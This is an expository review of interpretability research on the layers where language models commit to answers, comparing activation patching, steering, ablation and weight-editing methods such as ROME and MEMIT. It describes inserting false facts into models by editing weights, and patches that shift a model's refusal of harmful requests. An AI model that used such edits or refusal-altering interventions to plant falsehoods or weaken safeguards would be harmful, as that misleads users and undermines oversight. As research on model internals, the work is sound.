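# Do steering, editing and ablation studies agree on where language models commit to an answer?

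## What it means for a model to commit at a layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. It processes the text through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to around a hundred in large ones. Researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) want to know which layers form the answer. One way to find out is to swap an internal state, rewrite a weight or push the activations in some direction at a chosen layer, then check whether the output changes. Each of these methods works at some depths and fails at others, and the reported depths do not obviously match. Part of the mismatch arises because "commit" refers to several events that can happen at distant layers of the same network.

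### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector. This vector has 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and can have tens of thousands in bigger models. Each token position then carries a running vector through the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself.

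A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, taking something from the residual stream of one token and adding it to that of a later one. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms each position on its own. Both blocks add their result to the stream. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, the state hₗ that enters layer l leaves it as

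hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is what the attention block computes from hₗ, and mₗ is what the MLP block computes from hₗ + aₗ. Nothing in this update overwrites the old state. The vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added, and a piece of information, once there, stays until some later layer adds its negative.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by an output matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The model uses the state at each position to predict the token at the next position, so its prediction for the token that follows the input comes from the state at the input's final token (the last position). An earlier word can affect that prediction only if attention carries information from it to the last position at some layer.

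Models differ in how many layers they have, so a layer number alone doesn't show how far through a model the layer is. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so layer 14 of 28 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 0.5. Some evidence supports using this scale to compare models. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to every layer of a separately trained 14-billion-parameter one, and the maps fitted best between layers at the same relative depth. This result comes from one pair of models in one family, so it doesn't show that 0.5 means the same thing in every model.

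### Probes and the logit lens

Researchers have two common tools for reading a state without changing it. One is a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to recover a property from the activations at one layer. Researchers run inputs for which the property is known through the model, save the states, fit the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Doing this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. High accuracy at a layer means that the information is present there in a form a linear classifier can pick out, but it doesn't show whether any later layer uses that information.

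The logit lens, which needs no training, takes the output matrix that a model applies after its last layer and applies it to the intermediate states, showing which token the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) used it on GPT-2. In most cases the predictions were nonsense or shallow in the early layers, roughly right by the middle, and refined after that. One exception was the text "model with 175", where an intermediate prediction was "million" and a later one was a comma, though the text continued with "billion". In another, the right answer was to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, and it appeared only in the last few layers.

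*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes the lens as showing when and where the model commits to an output, but it also calls the method correlational. I think the caveat matters more than the description, so it is premature to speak of commitment on this evidence alone.

 

*PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token ranked first at layer 10 may no longer rank first at the final layer. Later layers may also depend on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

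The lens also relies on the assumption that intermediate layers store a concept along the same direction it will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) collects the cases where this assumption does not hold: readouts in early layers are unreliable, and the lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Two later versions of the lens are meant to fix this. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to bring the readout closer to the final output, but on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the readout tends to skip that step and show the final answer. The Jacobian lens describes a state by how a small change to it would affect the last layer. An answer that first appears late in the plain logit lens may therefore have formed late, or it may have been present earlier in a form that the output matrix cannot decode.

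### Readable, changeable, fixed

The claim that a model "has decided" by layer 20 can mean that the decision is readable there, so that a probe or a lens can recover the outcome from the state. It can also mean that the decision is still changeable, so that some intervention at layer 20 alters the outcome. Or it can mean that the decision is fixed, so that an intervention which altered the outcome at earlier layers no longer does. The last meaning is the one that matters for comparing interventions, so commitment here is the point after which a stated kind of intervention no longer changes the outcome.

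Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that accepts text, sound and images, shows all of these within its last dozen layers. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of several emotions by subtracting average activations on neutral samples from those on emotional ones. They added the direction at one layer at a time and had a separate classifier score the emotion of the resulting text. Steering worked best between layers 17 and 20, depending on the emotion and the steering strength. A probe for emotion reached 95% of its peak accuracy at layer 20. The emotion word entered the logit lens's top 50 candidates at a median of layer 23 across 90 runs. From layer 25 on, steering had almost no effect, and at layer 27, where the probe was most accurate, it did no better than adding a random direction.

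Wang and colleagues read this as a sequence in which steering peaks at layer 19, the probe saturates at layer 20, and the token follows at layer 23. The steering peak varies by more than one layer, so the order of the first two steps is uncertain. The loss of effect by layer 25 is harder to dismiss, since it means that the emotion is most readable in the final layers, where this steering cannot change it.

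No model is committed against every possible intervention. If experimenters replace the whole vector at the last position after the final layer with one from another prompt, the next token follows the replacement, because the output matrix receives nothing else. A report of commitment depth is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the intervention, its position and its size.

A failed intervention also doesn't show by itself that a model has committed. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied multi-digit addition in Olmo-3-7B, where the carries are known intermediate results. Probes recovered the carries with similar accuracy at every layer. Dalton then screened 31 layer boundaries for the most promising place to intervene and swapped activations there between pairs of problems with opposite carries. On 64 fresh pairs,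 the swap never produced the complete answer that the changed carry implied. Because the swap never worked, it can't be used to find a layer after which it stops working. The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than the swap covered, or the model may not add by carrying digits from column to column. Dalton leaves both possibilities open.

Commitment can also be measured in generated tokens instead of layers. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point in a written reply after which the model's preference between two answers no longer flips. Generating each token takes a complete pass through all the layers.

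### Why the depths come apart

Because the residual stream keeps what layers add to it, information can be present long before it affects the output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 research-planning dialogues between characters of differing expertise, none of whom stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's expertise did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for chance, and was near chance by layer 40. They then took the difference between the activations in two dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise and added it at various layers. On a scale where 1 means that the whole difference reaches a probe at the last layer, adding it at layer 8 scored 0.01, and adding it at layer 36 scored 0.86.

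The contrast is large, though the measure is somewhat biased toward late layers. It must approach 1 as the injection nears the last layer, because fewer layers remain to alter the difference. It also relies on a probe rather than the model's own text. But the most likely next tokens show a similar contrast. Late injections replaced about one in three of the top five, while injections at layer 8 replaced almost none. These results come from one model and a small synthetic set of conversations.

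*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite case in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the states at the object positions could flip the model's count, although probes found only weak traces of the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from those positions, but swapping the states had no effect. Attention had probably already moved the count to the position that produces the output, so the model no longer used the copy at the object positions.

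Language models show a similar handover. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters small calendar sums such as "two months from March is". At each layer they pushed either the state at the month word toward another month or the state at the last position toward another answer. Pushing the month word had the dominant effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and pushing the last position did in the last third. So at a relative depth of 0.8, the answer looks settled if the intervention is on "March" but still open if it is on the last position, even with the same model and prompt.

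Reading and intervening again point to different layers when researchers remove a direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) finds that in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, probes are most accurate at layer 22, but removing a direction does the most damage at layer 9. The results compare as follows on the common scale.

| Model (layers) | Source | Probe most accurate | Intervention | Where it takes effect |
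|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (28) | Wang and colleagues | 0.96 | adding a direction | peak at 0.71 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32) | Wang and colleagues | 0.78 | adding a direction | peak at 0.47 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36) | Wang and colleagues | 0.28 | adding a direction | peak at 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (80) | Okamoto and Sarti | 0.10 | adding an activation difference | 86% of full effect at 0.45 |
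| Pythia-410M (24) | *Refit the Probe* | 0.92 | removing a direction | peak at 0.38 |

The depths in the probe column span almost the whole network. The intervention depths are closer together, and Wang and colleagues call the zone where steering works an architectural invariant. That is a strong claim to base on three models. The spread from 0.47 to 0.71 would cover about twenty layers of an 80-layer network. In MiniCPM, steering four layers at once had no detectable effect on joy, the emotion easiest to steer in the other two models, so the peak there may not mean much. Wang and colleagues' published depths are up to 0.04 higher than those given here because they divide by the index of the last layer.

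### One stretch of layers, or several

There are still reasons to expect commitment to fall within a common range of layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models still performed well after changes to the middle layers, but not after changes to the first. Lad and colleagues propose, based on these and other measurements, that a model first assembles tokens into words and names, then builds features of the context, and only after about the halfway point converts those features into a prediction, which the last layers sharpen. During the feature-building stage, probes improve and patching has more effect, but the logit lens shows very little progress. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and their boundaries are fuzzy.

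Csordás and colleagues also found a break near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, testing mostly on ten grade-school maths problems. Layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less, and skipping them hardly affected the computation for later tokens, though it did affect the current prediction. If models switch from gathering context to forming a prediction at one place, every kind of intervention should reveal the switch.

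The evidence comes from four kinds of intervention. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model states a different fact. Steering adds a direction to the activations to push behaviour one way. Ablation removes a direction or a whole component. If there is one stretch of layers before which all four interventions are too early and after which all are too late, they should work at similar relative depths when the position and size of the change are the same. In that case, if a method worked at a relative depth of 0.2 in one study and 0.9 in another, something other than where the model commits would have to explain the difference.

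## Patching: when the output starts to follow a swapped state

Activation patching assumes less about how a model stores an answer than editing, steering or ablation do, because it inserts a state that the model computed on another input. It also gives the cleanest curves of effect against depth, but parts of those curves follow from the architecture and would look the same no matter how early or late the model committed to its answer.

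### Two runs and one copied state

Patching starts with two prompts that line up token by token but lead to different answers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) uses lists of countries and capitals whose last line names a country and leaves the capital blank. One prompt ends on Russia and the other on Japan. The experimenter runs the Japan prompt, which *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) calls the donor run, and saves the state at the word "Japan" after, say, layer 10. The experimenter then runs the Russia prompt (the recipient), replaces the state at "Russia" after layer 10 with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model now answers Tokyo instead of Moscow, the later layers took the country from that state. Repeating the swap at every layer gives a curve across layers.

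The simplest outcome to record is whether the top answer flips. A finer one is the share of the gap between the two runs that the swap closes. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, computes it from the logit of the donor's answer:

e(l) = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

A value of 0 means the swap at layer l changed nothing, and 1 means the recipient now scores that answer exactly as the donor did. The choice of measure affects how abrupt a result looks. The top answer changes when one token overtakes another, so even a smooth rise in the logits produces a sudden flip.

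*Beyond the Training Horizon* points out that copying a whole state may transfer several properties at once, including the meaning of a word and how far the computation on it has got. A successful swap therefore shows that something in the state affects the later layers, without identifying it.

### Both ends of the curve are fixed

Swapping the whole state at the last position after the final layer always makes the output follow the swapped state. If both prompts end with the same token, the same swap before the first layer does nothing, because the state there is just that token's vector, which is identical in both runs. The swap's effect must therefore rise from 0 to 1 across the layers, so its peak is uninformative. The useful measurements are the depth at which the rise begins and the number of layers it takes.

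*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the last-position state of requests that call for a tool, such as one about the weather in Tokyo, with the state from a greeting. In Gemma 3 4B, the average effect over five requests grew from 3.4 logits at layer 15 to 10.7 at the last layer, with no peak in between. Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B also had their largest average effects at the end. A late state contains the results of earlier layers, so a large effect there cannot show which layer first produced them. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) addresses this problem by excluding last-position sites beyond a relative depth of 0.90 and subtracting the effect of a random perturbation.

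When the prompts differ only in one earlier word, the effect of swapping that word's state must fall from 1 to 0 with depth, the reverse of the curve for a last-position swap. Before the first layer, the swap is equivalent to changing the prompt, so the answer changes too. After the final layer, it cannot affect the next token because no attention block remains to carry information to the last position. The depth at which the effect reaches 0 is the commitment depth for this intervention. A last-position swap has no such depth. Its curve shows when the last position begins to carry the answer, which many papers also call commitment.

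### A jump at about two thirds of the depth

*Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment*, retitled *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* in its second version (2026), uses the word in that second sense. The study swapped residual-stream states layer by layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Swaps in the lower layers barely changed behaviour. At a threshold between 62% and 71% of the model's depth, outputs flipped and the margin between the competing answers shifted strongly toward the donor's answer.

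The study included three controls. A random-norm control patches in a random vector of comparable length, to test whether any disturbance of that size would produce the transition. A self control writes a run's own state back into it and should change nothing. A position-shuffle control uses real states from the wrong token positions. None of them reproduced the transition. In Gemma and Qwen, the transition also stayed in the same place across random seeds and patch strengths.

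These models are small, and the largest has less than a twentieth of the parameters of Llama-3.3-70B. Lad and colleagues list GPT-2 Small at 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and Qwen2.5-1.5B at 28 layers; Gemma-2-2B has 26. The number of layers also limits how much we can conclude from the agreement between the models, because only one of GPT-2 Small's layers falls between 62 and 71%, and only two or three do in each of the others.

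From these results the study concludes that representations change continuously with depth while their causal effect jumps, so that probes showing gradual change and patches showing a sharp transition can both be right. The reconciliation is sensible, since a probe and a swap measure different things. Whether the causal effect really jumps is less clear. Graded measurements at the last position (or, in one case, at the token where the model starts to write its decision) vary a good deal:

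- In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies a number-comparison task, recovery rose from 0.09 to 0.55 at a single layer, layer 20.
- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) averaged over 160 pairs of prompts about short-term and long-term options. Swaps in one direction reached 50% of their full effect on the original answer at layer 25, 75% at layer 27 and 90% only at layer 32. In the other direction those layers were 27, 31 and 35.
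- *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) swapped the state of the token that begins a medical code. The swap had no effect before layer 16 and handed the decision to the donor from layer 24, and its effect nearly doubled again by layer 28.

The output's shift toward following the swapped state can take one layer or ten. Averaging may account for some of the gradual curves. If the shift is abrupt but happens at a different layer for each prompt, the mean over many prompts still rises smoothly. Only curves for single prompts could distinguish this from a gradual shift within each prompt.

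In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) found that patching began to affect the output many layers before most of its effect appeared. Rana asked the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with one-word answers, with and without an instruction not to use the obvious word. For 250 prompts, Rana copied the last-position state from the run without the instruction into the run with it and measured the change in the forbidden word's probability. The change was below 0.01 through layer 17. The early state at a single position does not carry the instruction's effect, and later layers can still use the instruction's tokens.

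When the model had obeyed, the probability began to rise at layer 18, a relative depth of 0.64. The rise was at most 0.07 at layer 25 (depth 0.89), 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27, the last. The final swap reproduces the run without the instruction, so 0.38 is the whole effect, and less than a fifth of it had appeared by layer 25. When the model had disobeyed, the swap lowered the probability instead, apparently because naming the word had made it more likely. That drop reached 0.14 by layer 23 and barely grew afterwards. So even within one model and one task, the depth at which the output follows a swapped state depends on whether the model obeyed.

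### Two phases in calendar sums

*Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026), the revised version of the calendar study described earlier, directly compares the input word and the last position. Its 144 prompts pair each of twelve intervals with each of twelve months. When scoring considered only the twelve month names, Llama 3.1 8B answered 95% of the prompts correctly, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%.

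The intervention is a close relative of patching. Instead of copying a state from one run, Haim and McNamee average the states of a token over all prompts that contain a given month, and take the difference between two such averages:

V(α, α′) = mean state for α′ − mean state for α

Adding this vector at the word "March" pushes the model's state there toward another month, such as April. For the last position, they group the prompts by the month the model predicts and take the same kind of difference, which gives a vector that pushes one answer toward another. They then measure, in logits, how far the model's preference moves from the old answer to the new one.

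The effect of patching moved from the month word to the last position about two thirds of the way through all three models. Because the input word and the answer are both months, the link between them might have been artificial, so Haim and McNamee also pushed the interval word from "two" toward "five" and again found the effect in the early phase. The pattern recurred with 49 prompts about days of the week and 144 about clock hours. The researchers placed the changeover at the layer where the curves for the two positions meet, and a second estimation method agreed to within 2.5% of the model's depth across the tasks.

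The consistency is impressive, but part of the pattern was almost inevitable. Every prompt in the months task ends with the word "is", so in the earliest layers the last position holds almost the same state in all 144 prompts. The averages for different answers nearly coincide there, and there is little difference to add. As with whole-state swaps, only the location of the changeover is an empirical result. The three tasks are also variants of one kind of modular arithmetic, as Haim and McNamee acknowledge.

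They then separated the direction of a state from its length. For the direction-only test, they turned the token's vector to point along the target average and kept its original length. At the last position this still worked in the late phase. For the length-only test they rescaled the vector to the target's average length and left its direction alone, and this did essentially nothing at any layer or position. They suggest an explanation in the output step. Writing the final state as its length times a unit vector gives

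logits = W · ‖h‖ · ĥ

where W is the output matrix. The length multiplies every logit by the same factor. It can make the distribution sharper or flatter, but it can't change which token comes first.

The direction-only test was largely ineffective on the input words at every depth. Haim and McNamee had predicted this because, in their data, the angles between states start to track differences in prediction only in the late phase. But giving "March" the average direction of "April" without changing its length should be close to replacing one word's state with the other's, and Zahedi and colleagues found that replacing a country's state changed nearly every answer. The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the difference. Until someone runs both tests on the same prompts, the late-phase result is safer to rely on.

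### What moves to the last position

A more detailed study of Llama-3.1-8B suggests what happens around the changeover. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked nearly the same questions ("what month is six months after August?") and swapped only a small part of the last-position state. They trained a matrix R whose k columns pick out the directions that carry one quantity, such as the starting month, and replaced the state only along those directions:

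h′ = h + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh)

In the month task, k was 8 out of 4,096 dimensions. The interval reached the last position at layer 15 of 32. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, swapping the starting month or the interval produced the answer for the new inputs more than 95% of the time. That block combined the inputs, so just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the result now worked on every test.

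The output follows a swapped state at layer 18, a relative depth of 0.56, but that state holds a number that later layers still have to turn into a month name. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 (August is month 8), and sometimes 114, but never a month. Moving the result of 6 + 8 into a calendar prompt produced February. The circular arrangement that these models use for months appeared at the last position only in layers 22 to 25.

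This probably explains why Haim and McNamee, studying the same model, place the changeover later by about a tenth of its depth. They grouped prompts by predicted month. Sums of 2 and 14 both give February, so before the model converts the sum to a month, each of their averages mixes two different sums, and the vector between two averages carries little information about either sum. Their intervention should become stronger once the state encodes the month itself. The two methods give different depths because they act on different stages of the same calculation.

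In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the input word's state stops affecting the answer abruptly. In an example from Zahedi and colleagues, replacing the state at "Russia" with one from a Japan prompt changes the answer from Moscow to Tokyo at layers up to 21, but the answer stays Moscow from layer 22 on. They call this the handoff, because by then the later tokens already carry the information needed for the answer. At its best layer, replacing the input word's state succeeded on 99% of country–capital items, 95% of product–company items, 88% of English–French translations and 80% of antonyms.

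They also tried a much smaller edit, which removes the part of the state that lies along one country's direction and adds some along another's. It moved the state by only 1 to 5% of its length and succeeded on 73% of country pairs at layer 20, but it stopped working at the same handoff as the larger edit. This suggests that editing the input word stops working because later tokens have already read it, not because the edit is too weak.

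In some models, the architecture limits how late swapping an input word's state can change the output. In Gemma-4-E4B, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse keys and values (the vectors through which attention reads other positions) from earlier layers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* notes that later computation never reads the states of non-final positions from layer 23 onward. Swapping an input word's state at that layer, a depth of 0.55, therefore cannot change the output, whether or not the model has worked out its answer.

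### Does two thirds hold in deeper models?

Most of these results come from models with 26 to 34 layers, and on the common scale many of them fall near two thirds.

| Model (layers) | Source | State changed | Result by relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (34) | Zahedi and colleagues | input word | works to 0.62, fails from 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B (32, 32, 28) | Haim and McNamee | input word, then last position | changeover near 0.67 |
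| GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B (12, 26, 28) | *Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment* | residual-stream state | outputs flip from 0.62–0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Feucht and colleagues | result, at last position | works from 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28) | Rana | last position | starts at 0.64; when the model obeyed, mostly after 0.89 |

The threshold may not fall at the same fraction of depth in larger networks. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked where predictive information sits in the residual stream of eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and divided their depth into three phases. The middle phase grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the first and last hardly grew. If the layers after the patching threshold belong to that last phase, their number should stay roughly constant as models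 get deeper. A threshold two thirds of the way through a 28-layer model leaves about nine layers after it. In an 80-layer model, leaving nine layers would put the threshold near 0.89 of the depth.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) tested a deeper network, with 64 layers. At each layer, it copied the states at the final two prompt positions from one run into another and measured how much of the gap in first-token logits the swap closed. The effect was small through layer 24 and levelled off from about layer 51, a relative depth of 0.80. That is later than two thirds, as would be expected if the last phase took a fixed number of layers regardless of network depth. But the sweep covered only 27 cases, and layer 51 is where the effect levelled off, which comes later than where it began to climb.

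### Errors that pass for findings

A comparison between models can go wrong if the patch comes too late for one of them. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes such a case with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The patches swapped harmful content into or out of a request, and an asymmetry score measured whether one kind of swap affected the model's tendency to refuse more than the other did. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo −0.20, a difference of 1.03 after rounding. Llama appeared to have a one-way latch that OLMo lacked.

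A sweep over layers suggested that the difference between Llama and OLMo depended partly on which layer was patched. Patching out harmful content changed Llama's response consistently at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had almost no effect at layer 16, where the same patch still changed OLMo's response strongly. As measured by this patch, Llama had committed to its response before layer 16, where Reblitz-Richardson was comparing the two models. When both were patched at layer 12, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, and the difference shrank to 0.26.

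The two estimates alone are not enough to show that the gap shrank, because the 95% interval around 1.03 runs from 0.16 to 1.61, which includes 0.26, and Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the smaller difference. The loss of effect at layer 16 is better evidence. It supports comparing models at a depth where the patch still works in both, rather than relying on matching relative depths alone.

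A model can also appear committed to an answer when the measured output has no room to change. In another of Reblitz-Richardson's tests, Llama already refused 83 to 100% of the requests, and patches meant to alter the refusal score erratically raised or lowered it. The same patches consistently shifted the model's moral judgement of the request, so they did work, but the refusal score was already at its ceiling.

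Software faults can produce equally plausible curves. A saved list of states usually begins with the token vectors, so a 24-layer model yields 25 states, and an experimenter who miscounts will copy each state into the wrong layer. Marín reports a similar indexing error in StableLM-2 1.6B. Marín ran models on a query followed by either a correct or an incorrect token, then copied states from the correct run into the incorrect one. In StableLM, recovery averaged about 1 at every depth and 1.38 on one class of queries. Marín attributes this to states from near the end of the network being copied into every layer, and excludes the model. Recovery was close to zero at every depth in LLaMA-2 13B, and small and erratic in Mistral 7B, so Marín concludes that no single layer holds the distinction between correct and incorrect tokens.

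That diagnosis is doubtful. The two runs differ only in their final token, and earlier positions cannot attend to it, so all their other states are identical. Copying the whole last-position state at any layer should therefore turn the incorrect run into the correct one from that layer on. Recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer, and even before the first, where the copy simply replaces the token. StableLM's average is closer to this than the near-zero results that Marín keeps, although its wide spread across queries shows that something is wrong there too. One possible cause of the near-zero results is a patch applied to an earlier position, which would give zero recovery at every layer. Until the corrected code has run on all three models, the published curves are weak evidence of where they store the distinction.

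Rana found a different fault in the first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, where each patch reused a cached state that earlier patches had altered. The rerun computes every patch from scratch and checks that patching nothing leaves the output unchanged. Writing a run's own state back into it at each layer would be a slightly stronger test. It would also catch a misaligned index, because copying a state into the wrong layer changes the output even when the state comes from the same run.

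## Knowledge editing: facts can be changed where they are not stored

A patch lasts for one run, while an edit to the weights persists. The best-known editing methods choose which layer to edit using causal tracing, a form of patching. They assume that a fact is easiest to change in the layer that stores it, which turned out to be wrong, at least by the most common measure of editing success.

### Causal tracing

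Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is in downtown" and Seattle. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt that gives the first two. In the clean run, the experimenter saves every internal state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the model usually loses the answer. In the third run the noise stays, but the experimenter restores one clean state at one token and one layer. The tracing effect is the probability that this wins back:

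tracing effect = p(object | noised subject, one clean state restored) − p(object | noised subject)

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLP outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for 1.6. Restoring late states at the last position of the prompt also had strong effects, but this must happen with any whole-state patch, so the effect in the early region is more informative.

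The peak at layer 15 alone doesn't show that the fact enters there. "Space Needle" spans several tokens, and restoring the last of them before attention has gathered the others recovers only part of the name. In much later layers, attention has already carried the subject's information to the last position of the prompt, so restoring the subject token has little effect. Meng and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they restored a state while holding the subject token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while the effect of restoring states in higher layers hardly changed. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up properties of the subject and add them to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last position.

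### Writing a fact into one layer, or six

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from the same paper, puts this account to the test by writing a new fact into one MLP block. The block expands the incoming state into a longer vector k and multiplies k by a matrix W to get its output. ROME treats W as a memory, with k as the key and Wk as the value stored under it. Given a key k\* for the subject and a value v\* for the new fact, it replaces W with

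W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with k\*. The update is called "rank-one" because the added term is a column times a row.

The key is the average of k at the last token of the subject's name, over a set of short random texts that end with the name. Causal tracing identified this token, which is also the first position where attention can draw on the whole name. Gradient descent finds the value, v\*, by adjusting the block's output at that token until the model gives the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". This search does not require v\* to resemble an output that the layer would normally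 produce.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled. In GPT-2 XL, the new object became more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96% of paraphrased prompts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine but still gave astronomy as the field of the physicist Robert Millikan. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and at the 18th layer, close to the tracing peak. Meng and colleagues used averaged tracing results to choose layer 6 as the default for GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

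MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over a range of layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the state z that the subject's last token should have at the top layer of the range, L, for the model to give the new answer. Then it works upwards. At each layer l it measures the gap that remains between z and the current state at L, and changes the weights so that the MLP output moves by about

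(z − h_L) / (L − l + 1)

With six layers, the change to the first closes a sixth of the gap, the change to the second closes a fifth of what is left, and the change to the last closes the remainder. Small changes in several layers seem to do less damage than large ones in a single layer. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave 96.7% of the new answers, compared with 21.0% when the experimenters applied ROME one fact at a time.

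### Tracing does not predict where edits work

The match between tracing and editing in GPT-2 XL was a match between averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked it fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then edited each fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and scored the result by how much of the possible gain in the new object's probability the edit achieved:

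rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

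Nearly all of the variance behind the 94.7% must come from the failure at layer 28, because the other eight averages lie within four points of one another. The figure is therefore not evidence of a finely graded preference among layers. The failure follows from the architecture, since ROME writes at the subject's last token and a change there in the final layer cannot reach the last position. Scores at the other layers are near 100%, which also leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different way of locating facts, and reached the same conclusion each time, so the negative result doesn't depend on these near-ceiling scores, although the 94.7% largely does.

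They also asked whether tracing might predict success at other kinds of edits. Besides the usual problem of injecting an error, they set up four variants, illustrated here with the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Variant | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | normal prompt | raise the probability of "Sweden" |
| Tracing Reversal | normal prompt | raise whatever the model answers when noise hides the subject |
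| Fact Erasure | normal prompt | lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact Amplification | normal prompt | raise the probability of "Spain" further |
| Fact Forcing | subject blurred with noise | raise the probability of "Spain" |

Hase and colleagues tried each variant of the editing task with ROME, with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. Once the regression included the choice of layer, tracing showed a clear link to editing success only for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3 percentage points of explained variance (3.2 at most). Elsewhere it added at most 1.5. The noise added to the subject's name must explain this link, because they could rule out the other differences between variants. Error Injection and Fact Amplification have different targets but gave similar results, and so did raising and lowering the probability of the same answer. Like a restored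 state in causal tracing, an edit in Fact Forcing has to bring back an answer that the noised name no longer triggers, which has little practical use in model editing.

### How an edit succeeds in the wrong layer

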